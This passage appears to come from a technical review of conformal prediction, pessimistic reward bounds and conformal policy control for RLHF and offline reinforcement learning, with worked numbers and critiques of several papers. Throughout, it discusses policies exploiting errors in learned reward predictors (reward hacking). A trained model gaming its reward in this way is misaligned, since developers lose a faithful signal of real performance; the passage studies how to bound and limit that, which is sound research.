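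The two approaches also bound different quantities. Pessimism needs a lower bound on expected reward, while a conformal bound applies to a single label, including the expert's noise. Suppose ratings for one behaviour are normal with a mean of 7 and a standard deviation of 2, and ratings for another are normal with a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 0.3. The exact 90% lower bounds are 4.4 for the first and 4.6 for the second. A policy trained on these bounds chooses the second behaviour, giving up two points of expected reward to avoid noisy ratings, and more data would not change this.

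The lower bound can also exceed the expected reward, because failures rarer than α can be arbitrarily bad without lowering the bound. An engineer worried about rare accidents would need a much smaller α, and therefore many more labels.

### Correcting for many candidates

For a fixed number of candidates M, the engineer can give each bound a miss rate of α/M, so that the probability that any of them fails is at most α. This works for best-of-N selection from the behaviour policy, because each candidate, before selection, comes from the same distribution as the calibration cases. The guarantee holds for any selection rule, and the failures don't have to be independent.

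The table shows the cost at α = 0.1. The margin in the last column assumes normal errors and unlimited calibration data.

| Candidates | Coverage required per bound | Labels needed for a finite bound | Margin in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 9 | 1.3 |
| 16 | 99.4% | 159 | 2.5 |
| 64 | 99.8% | 639 | 3.0 |
| 1,000 | 99.99% | 9,999 | 3.7 |
| 5,000 | 99.998% | 49,999 | 4.1 |

As the number of candidates increases, the margin grows slowly, but the number of labels needed grows in proportion. Someone who assumes normal errors could estimate the standard deviation from 50 labels and multiply it by 4.1 to get the margin. Conformal prediction makes no such assumption, so it needs enough labels to include the rare large errors that the margin has to cover.

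Labelling in groups requires slightly fewer labels. The expert rates all 16 candidates for each of at least nine prompts, for a minimum of 144 labels, and the largest overestimate for each prompt is its nonconformity score. The resulting margin covers the overestimates of all 16 candidates for a new prompt with 90% probability.

If the expert rates only the selected candidate for each prompt, nine labels are enough, but the bound then applies only to that selection rule. When interval widths vary, this makes calibration circular, because the selected candidate depends on q and q depends on the errors of the selected candidates. The engineer can avoid this by first fixing a penalty k, then selecting the candidate with the highest f(x) − k·u(x), and finally calibrating a margin for the selected candidates. The calibrated bound describes the selected responses but no longer affects which ones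 are selected.

None of these corrections extends to full policy training. A language model can write far more distinct responses than any expert could label for calibration, and a trained policy no longer draws its responses from the calibration distribution.

### Giving uncertain rewards less weight

Pan and colleagues use interval widths to change how strongly each response affects training, instead of lowering its reward. Their method builds on group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which samples several responses to a prompt and gives each an advantage,

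(rᵢ − mean)/(standard deviation),

where rᵢ is the predicted reward and the mean and standard deviation are those of the group. Training makes responses with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely, in proportion to their size.

The predicted reward is the median of the quantiles that the predictor outputs. Calibration sets how many neighbouring quantiles each interval must span. This number is the same for all responses, so differences in width come from the spacing of the learned quantiles.

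During policy training, the method converts the width of each interval into a noise variance,

noiseᵢ = (widthᵢ/z)²,

where z is 1.64 for 90% intervals. It then subtracts the average noise from the variance of the group's rewards,

signal = max{0, group variance − average noise} + a small constant,

and computes a new advantage,

signal/(signal + noiseᵢ) · (rᵢ − mean)/√signal.

The first factor is near 1 for a narrow interval and near 0 for a very wide one.

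The conversion from width to variance overestimates the variance by a factor of four. For a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, the full interval is 2zσ wide. Dividing by z gives 2σ, and squaring gives 4σ². The correct formula uses half the width.

This error can stop training on a whole group of responses. Suppose the rewards in a group have a standard deviation of 2 and each has a noise standard deviation of 1. The correct noise variance is 1, so the signal variance is 4 − 1 = 3, and a response two points above the mean has an advantage of 0.87, compared with 1 in ordinary GRPO. The printed formula gives a noise variance of 4, which leaves a signal variance of zero apart from the small constant, so all the advantages nearly vanish.

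Even with the correct conversion, a second problem is that the interval's width includes rating noise, because the interval covers the expert's label. The predicted rewards do not contain this noise. If the predictor in this example were perfect and all the noise came from the expert, none of the differences between predicted rewards would be due to noise, but the method would still subtract the rating noise from them and shrink the advantages.

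Shrinking an advantage also differs from training on a lower bound because shrinking never changes the advantage's sign. A response with an unreliable high score still gets a positive advantage, but a smaller one. A response with an unreliable low score gets a weaker penalty, whereas a lower bound would make the penalty stronger.

Pan and colleagues illustrate their method with four responses to a request for a brief tip. A helpful response scores 8, and a long, repetitive one scores 20 and raises the group mean to 9. In ordinary GRPO, their advantages are −0.15 and +1.66. The new formula keeps the unweighted mean of 9, so the helpful response still has a negative advantage. If the true noise has a standard deviation of 12 for the repetitive response and 1 for the other three, the corrected formula cuts the repetitive response's advantage to about +0.2 but also lowers the helpful response's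 to about −0.3. With 90% lower bounds, the helpful response would score 6.7 and the repetitive one 4.6, which reverses their order.

### How well the widths rank errors

Pan and colleagues tested whether narrow intervals indicate accurate predictions. They used three collections of rated responses: HelpSteer (helpfulness), UltraFeedback (overall quality) and PKU-SafeRLHF (severity of harm). For each method, they kept the half of the test cases with the lowest estimated uncertainty and measured R², the share of the variance in labels that the predictions explain.

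| Data set | Random half | Plain split conformal | Best competing method | Pan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer | 0.357 | 0.378 | 0.527 | 0.543 |
| UltraFeedback | 0.563 | 0.609 | 0.770 | 0.794 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 0.850 | 0.866 | 0.955 | 0.985 |

The new method was best on all three data sets, but only slightly better than the strongest competitor on the first two. Plain split conformal prediction did little better than picking cases at random, as expected, because its intervals all have the same width.

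On UltraFeedback, the mean squared error fell from 1.48 in a random half to 0.38 in the half selected by the new method. Part of this drop occurred because the labels in the selected half were easier to predict, since the reported figures imply that their variance was about 1.9, compared with 3.4 in a random half. R², which accounts for this difference, still improved. The comparison does not include coverage or average width.

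The calibration cases were a random fifth of each training set, so the experiment also provides little evidence about responses from a policy that has learned to exploit the predictor. Pan and colleagues write in the abstract that the method reduces reward hacking, but none of their reported experiments trains a policy. They leave broader tests of online training to future work and warn that severe shift during training may make the intervals less reliable.

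In *Conformal Feedback Alignment*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained policies on preference pairs with conformal weights. Their conformal sets measure how typical an answer is of the model that wrote it, and a pair's weight depends on which sets its two answers belong to. They trained three language models on three data sets with two training methods. In all 18 comparisons, the weighted version scored higher than the unweighted one, by 0.3 to 1.6 points on a 100-point scale with GPT-4o as the judge. These gains are small, and they come from weighting the training pairs rather than from training the policy to maximise a lower reward bound.

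### A conformal scale for ensemble disagreement

In offline reinforcement learning with known rewards, conformal prediction can be applied to a different uncertain quantity, the value of a state, which is the total reward the agent can expect from that state onwards. *UNIQ* (Upadhyay, 2026) adapts implicit Q-learning (IQL) to estimate values more cautiously in states where the data are sparse.

IQL estimates the value of a state as an expectile of the outcomes in the data. An expectile is a weighted average controlled by a parameter τ (tau). At τ = 0.5 it is the ordinary mean, and as τ approaches 1 it moves towards the best outcome. IQL uses the same τ everywhere, while UNIQ chooses it for each state:

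1. Train three versions of the value function and take the standard deviation of their estimates in each state as the disagreement.
2. On a held-out fifth of the recorded steps, compute how far the estimated value of a state differs from the reward received plus the discounted value of the next state. Take the 90% quantile of these errors as q.
3. Divide the disagreement in each state by q to get u.
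4. Use a high τ where u is small and a low τ where it is large.

With the settings for most tasks, τ is about 0.90 when the three versions agree, 0.70 at u = 1 and 0.50 at u = 2. UNIQ also subtracts κ (kappa) times the disagreement from the value of the next state, where κ is 0 or 0.5 depending on the task.

The quantile q has a conformal guarantee for the errors in step 2, but not for the disagreement it rescales. Three value functions can agree and all be wrong. Upadhyay calls q a "scale factor rather than a per-state conformal guarantee". Dividing by the same q everywhere doesn't change the ranking of states by uncertainty. The size of q only determines how much disagreement is needed to lower τ.

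On nine simulated walking and running tasks, UNIQ averaged 85.2 over three runs, compared with a published average of 81.6 for IQL. It scored higher than IQL on all nine tasks, by 0.1 to 8.1 points. Two methods with stronger regularisation, ReBRAC and EDAC, had published averages of 89.7 and 92.9.

Upadhyay's ablations, which removed one part of the method at a time, do not show that the conformal step caused the improvement. They cover four tasks with one run each. The full method averaged 59.4 and the version without conformal scaling averaged 45.2, but the full method used a separate κ for each task, while the other version used κ = 1 for all of them. With conformal scaling and κ = 1 for every task, the average was 48.0, so the scaling itself accounts for about 3 of the 14 points. A fixed τ, also with κ = 1, averaged 49.1, slightly more than the adaptive version.

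A version with a single value function averaged 59.1, almost the same as the full method. With only one function there is no disagreement to measure, so u is zero in every state and neither τ nor the penalty varies. The remaining differences are also close to the variation between runs. Two entries in the ablation table appear to use identical settings with κ = 0, but average 56.1 and 57.7.

### Lower bounds from parameter uncertainty

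Some methods get closer to the simultaneous bounds that pessimism needs by assuming a model of the reward. Liu, Lu and Sun (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback*, assume that the expected reward is a weighted sum of known features of the prompt and response. They estimate the weights from pairwise preferences and allow some raters to be more reliable than others. The uncertainty in the estimated weights gives a lower bound on each response's expected reward, and a pessimistic version of best-of-N selection returns the response with the highest bound.

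This bound applies to the expected reward, so it approaches the true value as data accumulate, whereas a conformal margin never falls below the noise in the labels. In simulations where the model's assumptions held, 95% intervals for the weights covered the true values close to 95% of the time, and their average length fell from 2.55 with 200 comparisons to 1.26 with 600. The loss from pessimistic selection shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of comparisons, and depends on how well the data cover the best responses.

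Because all responses share the same weights, a confidence region for the weights bounds the reward of every possible response at once. These bounds widen as the number of features grows. If the estimated weights are normally distributed, a 90% interval for one response extends 1.64 standard errors on either side. To cover all responses simultaneously, the intervals must extend 2.5 standard errors with three features and about 65 with 4,096, a typical number for the last layer of a language model. The bounds also fail if the true reward is not a weighted sum of the chosen features, and training may well lead the policy to responses for which it isn't.

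Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive the size of the penalty from the training objective. Suppose the policy maximises reward minus β times the KL divergence from a reference policy. An imagined adversary may lower the reward by changing its distribution, but pays β times the KL divergence of that change. If the reward is normally distributed with mean m and variance σ², the worst case is

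m − σ²/(2β).

Doubling the uncertainty quadruples this penalty but only doubles the margin of an ordinary lower bound. The formula depends on an accurate σ², which is hard to get from a few reward models. With five models, the estimated variance has a relative standard error of about 71%. A conformal quantile could correct an overall scale error in σ, but not estimates that are too small specifically for the responses the policy favours. The paper is theoretical and includes no training runs.

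### Pessimistic rewards for unlabelled episodes

The robot's engineer has 5,000 unlabelled episodes and only a few ratings. Hu, Yang and colleagues (2023) study this situation in *The Provable Benefits of Unsupervised Data Sharing for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, although their labels are rewards for individual steps. They fit a reward model to the labelled steps, give each unlabelled step a cautious estimate of its reward, and train the policy on both sets of steps. In their theory, which assumes a linear reward and linear dynamics, this estimate is a lower bound on the reward for all states and actions at once, with negative values set to zero.

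Their bound on the policy's loss has two parts. One comes from uncertainty about the effects of actions, and shrinks with more data, labelled or not. The other comes from uncertainty about the rewards, and shrinks only with more labelled data. Another 5,000 unlabelled recordings would therefore reduce the robot's uncertainty about how cups move, but not about how the expert rates a spill. *Uncertainty-Guided Reward Labeling for Reinforcement Learning under Limited Feedback* (2026) builds on this separation, with an error term for the recorded data that does not depend on which steps have labels.

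For neural networks, Hu and colleagues replace the linear bound with the lowest prediction from ten reward models, minus k times the standard deviation of the ten predictions. This version has no coverage guarantee. They compared it with using ordinary predicted rewards and with giving every unlabelled step a reward of zero, an extremely cautious method from *How to Leverage Unlabeled Data in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Kumar and colleagues, 2022). The table shows scores on two simulated robots when the labelled and unlabelled data came from very different policies.

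| Robot | Labelled data | Unlabelled data | Zero reward | Predicted reward | Pessimistic reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | expert | random | 53.3 | 27.9 | 42.7 | 18.1 |
| Hopper | random | expert | 4.3 | 84.7 | 92.3 | 40.1 |
| Walker2d | expert | random | 25.7 | 2.7 | 39.5 | 22.6 |
| Walker2d | random | expert | 0.4 | 95.3 | 101.4 | 15.8 |

Training on pessimistic rewards beat training on ordinary predictions in all four settings, and in five of the six settings where both kinds of data came from a medium-quality policy. Setting the unlabelled rewards to zero worked well when the unlabelled behaviour was poor and very badly when it was expert. The last column should be read with some caution, because training on the true rewards gave lower scores than training on pessimistic ones. The benefit therefore cannot come only from more accurate rewards.

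The rule for choosing k would also be risky for a policy that exploits the predictor. Hu and colleagues set k in proportion to how far the average predicted reward falls from the labelled to the unlabelled data, and to zero if it rises. Exploitation raises the predicted reward, so this part of the penalty disappears when it is most needed. The penalty then comes only from taking the minimum of the ten models' predictions, which is typically about 1.5 standard deviations below their mean and does not help if all ten make the same mistake.

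*LatentCP-DPO* (2026) combines conformal sets with pessimism in direct preference optimisation, which trains a language model on preferences without a separate reward predictor. Its bound on the policy's loss has a similar structure to Hu and colleagues' bound. One part shrinks in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of unlabelled training prompts, but the loss due to the conformal sets can persist however many prompts the developer adds. Tightening one of the method's tolerances reduces one source of this loss but can enlarge the prediction sets, so it doesn't necessarily improve the overall bound.

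## Can the policy be limited so that the guarantee holds?

Training on lower reward bounds can push a policy towards the episodes where those bounds fail. Another option is to limit how far the policy moves. In *Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026), the user sets an acceptable failure rate and uses calibration data to find how far the policy may move from one that is already safe. The usual approach is to fix the policy and widen its intervals.

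*Bayesian Optimization with Conformal Prediction Sets* (Stanton, Maddox and Wilson, 2023) is a precursor to this idea. It restricted a search algorithm to regions where the conformal sets stayed below a chosen width. The method controlled only miscoverage, and it was circular because the sets and the search policy depended on each other. No theorem at the time covered repeated rounds of this feedback.

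### The bias from choosing a policy by its estimated risk

An engineer might estimate the failure rate of several candidate policies and deploy the most strongly optimised one that looks safe. This favours candidates whose failure rate the data happen to understate, just as best-of-N selection favours responses whose reward is overestimated. So an interval that is valid for a policy fixed in advance is not valid if the engineer chose the policy by looking at its interval.

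Aldirawi, Li and Guo (2026), in *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses*, give a formula for a simple case. Each of m candidates has the same true failure rate p and passes a safety check with probability s, independently of the others. If none passes, the engineer keeps a policy that never fails. The expected failure rate is then

p · (1 − (1 − s)ᵐ).

Suppose p is 15%, the target is 10%, and a candidate passes if at most 4 of its 50 labelled episodes fail. Each candidate has an 11% chance of passing. With one candidate, the expected failure rate is 1.7%, because the check usually rejects it. With 20 candidates, at least one passes 91% of the time, and the expected rate is 13.6%. When the engineer reweights one calibration set for all the candidates, the candidates' estimates are correlated, which usually reduces the bias but does not remove it.

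### Conformal risk control

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, extended conformal prediction from misses to other kinds of loss. Let Lᵢ(c) be the loss on case i when the user chooses a level of caution c, and let B be the largest possible loss. The method picks the smallest c for which

(L₁(c) + … + Lₙ(c) + B)/(n + 1) ≤ α.

B allows for the unknown loss on the new case. If the cases are exchangeable and more caution never increases a loss, the expected loss on the new case is at most α.

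Split conformal prediction is a special case in which c is the margin q and the loss is 1 for a miss and 0 for a hit. With 50 cases and α = 0.1, the formula allows four misses, so q is the 46th smallest error, as before. The loss could also be the number of points by which a lower reward bound exceeds the label, up to 10. To keep the average excess at or below 0.5 points, the engineer needs a margin at which the lower bounds for the 50 calibration cases exceed the labels by a total of at most 0.5 × 51 − 10 = 15.5 points.

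The proof compares c with an ideal level c\*, the smallest at which the average loss over all n + 1 cases is at most α. By exchangeability, each case is equally likely to be the new one, so the expected new loss at c\* is at most α. The engineer cannot compute c\* because the new loss is unknown, but using B in its place makes c at least as cautious as c\*. More caution never increases the loss, so the expected new loss at c is also at most α.

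This last step fails if caution can increase the loss. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that the expected loss can then come arbitrarily close to B, whatever α the user chose. Limiting a policy raises this problem. The loss on a given episode is fixed, and the limit only changes how often the policy produces that episode, so the failure rate may rise and fall as the limit loosens. For example, a robot might spill more as it speeds up, then less once it also adopts the firmer grip it learned in training.

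One remedy is to replace each case's loss with its highest value at the same or any greater level of caution. This restores the guarantee but can be far too cautious. Prinster and colleagues instead start at the safest setting and relax it step by step, stopping before the average loss first exceeds the target. They give an example with three cases in which this procedure's expected loss is 1.5 times the target, so their guarantee also depends on stability, meaning that replacing one calibration case should barely change the chosen setting.

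Angelopoulos (2026), in *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses*, developed a similar guarantee at the same time. It compares the actual selection rule with a reference rule that also uses the new case. If the reference rule meets the target, the actual rule's loss exceeds the target by at most the extra loss from leaving out the new case.

Aldirawi and colleagues do not assume stability, but their bound grows with the number of settings the user considers. With 100 settings, losses between 0 and 1, and 1,000 calibration cases, the expected loss can exceed the target by up to 5.6 percentage points. The same formula gives an excess of up to 12.6 points for 200 cases, which is larger than a target of 10%.

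### Capping the likelihood ratio

Conformal policy control starts from a safe policy π₀ and an optimised policy π, which the developer can train in any way. It combines them by capping the likelihood ratio at β (beta):

π_β(a | x) = min{π(a | x), β · π₀(a | x)} / Z,

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. A very small β gives back the safe policy, and a large one gives the optimised policy.

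In the earlier cup example, the robot goes slowly 80% of the time under the old policy and 20% under the new one. With β = 1, both minima are 0.2, so the capped policy goes slowly half the time. With β = 0.25 it matches the old policy, and with β = 4 it matches the new one.

The method has five steps:

1. Collect labelled episodes from the safe policy. Use some to train the optimised policy and keep the others for calibration.
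2. Start with the smallest cap on a list. Weight each calibration case by its probability under the capped policy divided by its probability under the safe policy.
3. Find the largest weight, w_max, that any new case could have, and compute the weighted risk (w₁L₁ + … + wₙLₙ + w_max · B)/(w₁ + … + wₙ + w_max).
4. If this is at most α, try the next larger cap. Otherwise stop and keep the last cap that passed.
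5. To act, draw an action from the optimised policy and accept it with probability min{1, β · π₀/π}. Repeat until an action is accepted.

The third step uses the largest possible weight because calibration happens before the policy acts. When the calibration data come from several earlier policies, the many-round weights described above replace the simple ratios.

The last step applies rejection sampling to actions instead of labelled cases. With β = 1, the robot accepts every slow trip that the optimised policy proposes and a quarter of the quick ones, which gives the even split. It can also draw actions from the safe policy and accept each one with probability min{1, π/(β · π₀)}, which is more efficient when β is small.

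### The theorem and its assumptions

Prinster and colleagues prove that the expected loss under the capped policy is at most

α + max{α, B − α} · ε,

where ε is a bound on the average relative change in the chosen cap when one calibration case replaces another. If α is 0.1, B is 1 and replacing a case changes the cap by 5% on average, the bound is 14.5%. The method meets the 10% target exactly only if the cap doesn't change at all.

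A stable cap is enough because multiplying the cap, β, by some factor changes the probability of any action by at most that factor. The engineer therefore doesn't need to assume anything about how smoothly the expert's ratings change with the robot's behaviour.

The theorem requires the safe policy's true risk to be at most α and the losses to lie between 0 and B. Every policy must be able to produce any output that the others can, which the developer can ensure by mixing a little of the safe policy into the optimised one. The weights must be exact, and the safe policy must pass the weighted test on the calibration data. If the safe policy fails the test, the method deploys it unchanged.

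### Applying the method to a learned reward

The robot's engineer could apply Prinster and colleagues' method to learned rewards, although their paper does not. The engineer would set the loss to 1 when the predictor overstates the label by more than a margin fixed in advance, say 1.5 points. If this happens in at most 10% of episodes, f(x) − 1.5 is a lower bound on the reward with 90% coverage under the capped policy.

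Suppose the expert labels 200 calibration trips from the safe policy. Of the 160 slow trips, 4 fail, and of the 40 quick ones, 8 fail. The failure rate is 6% under the safe policy and an estimated 16.5% under the optimised one. At a 10% target, the search stops at a cap of about 0.61, which lets the robot go quickly on 38% of trips instead of 20%. The weighted failure rate of the calibration trips is then 9.1%, and the allowance for the new trip makes up the rest of the 10%. One more failure among the quick trips would have lowered the cap to 0.51. However, replacing a calibration trip would usually swap one successful trip for another and change the cap very little.

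The allowance limits the policy even if no calibration case fails. With 200 cases whose weights average 1, the weighted risk can be at most 10% only if

w_max/(200 + w_max) ≤ 0.1,

so w_max can be at most about 22. This is the same limit beyond which a weighted conformal interval becomes infinite. Since w_max is at least β whenever the cap affects some action, the engineer cannot certify any such cap above about 22. A weighted failure rate of 5% would halve this limit.

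Capping the weight at 22 keeps the policy within 3.1 nats (ln 22) of the safe policy in KL divergence. In the earlier example of a 200-token response, training moved the language model by 10 nats, so the cap would undo much of that change. Best-of-16 selection has a maximum ratio of 16 and could pass without a cap, but only if the weighted failures among the 200 calibration cases add up to 5.6 or less.

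The safe policy's failure rate also has to start well below the target. If the engineer sets the margin so that the safe policy already fails at the target rate of 10%, as in ordinary calibration, the policy has no room to change. A wider margin lets the policy move further but makes the lower reward bound less informative.

The engineer could also define the loss without the predictor, counting an episode as a failure if the expert rates it below 5. The method would then directly limit the share of bad episodes, no matter how much the predictor overrates them.

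### Experiments

The medical question-answering experiment tested the new form of risk control with a fixed policy. It used MedLFQA, a collection of roughly 4,900 health questions. GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote the answers, GPT-4o split them into separate claims, and GPT-3.5 Turbo checked each claim against a reference answer. The method kept claims whose confidence score exceeded a threshold, and the loss was the share of kept claims that were false.

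This loss can rise as the threshold becomes stricter. If an answer has two true claims and one false one, removing a true claim raises the false share from a third to a half. Prinster and colleagues used 70% of the data for calibration and tested 20 targets between 0.5% and 10%. Averaged over 25 random splits, the false share stayed at or below every target. The method kept at least as many true claims as two alternatives with established guarantees, and often many more.

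The other experiments did limit a policy, in active learning, where an algorithm chooses which records to label next. The researchers used data on robot-arm movements, aerofoil noise and medical spending, and marked unusual records as likely to violate an artificial constraint. The algorithm preferred records on which its model was uncertain, so it tended to choose violations. Each run began with 48 labelled records, about ten of them for calibration, and added one record in each of ten rounds.

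With a 20% target, the method controlled the violation rate while the model's test error fell. In some cases the error ended up lower than it did without any limit. Records that violated the constraint also had noisier labels, so part of this benefit may come from how the researchers built the task.

The sequence-design experiment used an artificial task that imitates protein engineering. Each design was a string of 32 symbols from an alphabet of 32, and it scored higher the more completely it contained four hidden patterns. Designs with certain pairs of neighbouring symbols were infeasible. A genetic algorithm produced about 100,000 scored sequences, and Prinster and colleagues trained a 14-million-parameter language model on improvements found among them. This model was the safe policy. They then trained it further with up to 20 rounds of direct preference optimisation.

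Without a cap, more than 80% of the proposed sequences soon became infeasible. The cap kept the infeasible share under control, and scores still improved. The runs that slightly outperformed the uncapped policy had target infeasible shares above 60%, so "moderate" control allowed most proposals to fail. These runs probably did better because they wasted fewer trials on infeasible sequences. A failure in this task only uses up one trial, so the result is little evidence about settings where failures do lasting harm.

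### Limits of the guarantee

The requirement for a safe starting policy is easy to meet if the user accepts a high failure rate, but the guarantee is then weak. A policy that is barely safe may also fail the check by chance. With 200 calibration cases and a 10% target, a policy with a true failure rate of 9% fails the check about a third of the time.

The theorem requires exact weights, but the experiments used approximate ones. Because exact weights are impractical after many rounds, Prinster and colleagues treat the past data as independent draws from a mixture of the earlier policies. They also estimate w_max as the largest weight in a sample of proposals. If rare proposals with larger weights are missing from the sample, the allowance is too small.

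Like marginal coverage, the guarantee holds on average over contexts and calibration sets. In the cup example, the capped policy meets the 10% target overall, but 20% of its quick trips still fail.

*Conformal Policy Learning with Distribution-Free Safety Guarantees* (Jin and Egami, 2026) presents a different method, for deciding whether to give each person a new treatment instead of the usual one. It limits the probability that a person receives the new treatment and does worse than they would have done with the usual one. In a randomised experiment, this limit holds for any sample size, without a stability term. The method handles only a choice between two options where the outcome is either good or bad, so it could help decide when to use a new policy but not how far to train it.

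The cap also corrects only for changes in the policy's actions. If a developer calibrates on mathematics prompts and users then ask about law, the failure rate can exceed the target even though the policy has not changed. It can also exceed the target if the expert's standards change.

Rejection sampling requires extra computation, but the calibration limit also limits how much. Drawing from the safe policy takes β/Z attempts per accepted action on average, which is at most w_max whenever the cap affects some action in that context. With 200 calibration cases, a cap within the calibration limit therefore requires at most about 22 attempts on average. A robot can use rejection sampling only if its policy can propose actions without carrying them out.

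### Comparison with a KL penalty

Developers usually keep a language model near its starting policy by subtracting a KL penalty from the predicted reward. The strength of the penalty does not correspond to any known failure rate. To find a suitable strength, a developer has to train several policies, label responses from each and choose one. This brings back the selection bias unless the developer checks the chosen policy with fresh labels. With conformal policy control, the user states the acceptable failure rate, and the method sets the cap using only data from the safe policy.

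KL divergence is also an average, so it can stay small while a rare action becomes far more common. If the safe policy throws one cup in 100,000 and the new policy throws one in 100, the ratio of the two rates is 1,000, but the KL divergence is only about 0.06 nats. Capping the ratio at 22 would limit the new policy's rate to about 22 in 100,000.

A policy trained with a KL penalty multiplies each response's original probability by a factor that grows exponentially with its predicted reward. If this factor is capped, a response with an extreme predicted reward gains no more than one that just reaches the cap, which weakens the incentive to exploit the predictor's largest errors. A developer can combine the two methods by training with a KL penalty and then capping the factor in the resulting policy.

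The experiments do not compare the cap with a tuned KL penalty. In the sequence-design task, direct preference optimisation included a form of KL regularisation, but at only one strength. Prinster and colleagues also tested a standard method for constrained optimisation with and without the cap, on a two-dimensional problem with a 40% limit on violations. Without the cap, the method exceeded the limit at all three settings of its sampling temperature, which controls how strongly it favours promising points. With the cap, violations stayed well below 40% and the reward was similar or better.

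In principle, a developer could calibrate the strength of the KL penalty instead of the cap, because the general theorem covers other ways of limiting a policy. But the stability term would be much larger. Suppose the policy is proportional to π₀ · exp(λ · f(x)), with predicted rewards from 0 to 10 and λ up to 1. Changing λ by 5% can then change the probability of a response by a factor of up to 1.05¹⁰, or 63%, whereas changing the cap by 5% changes it by at most 5%.
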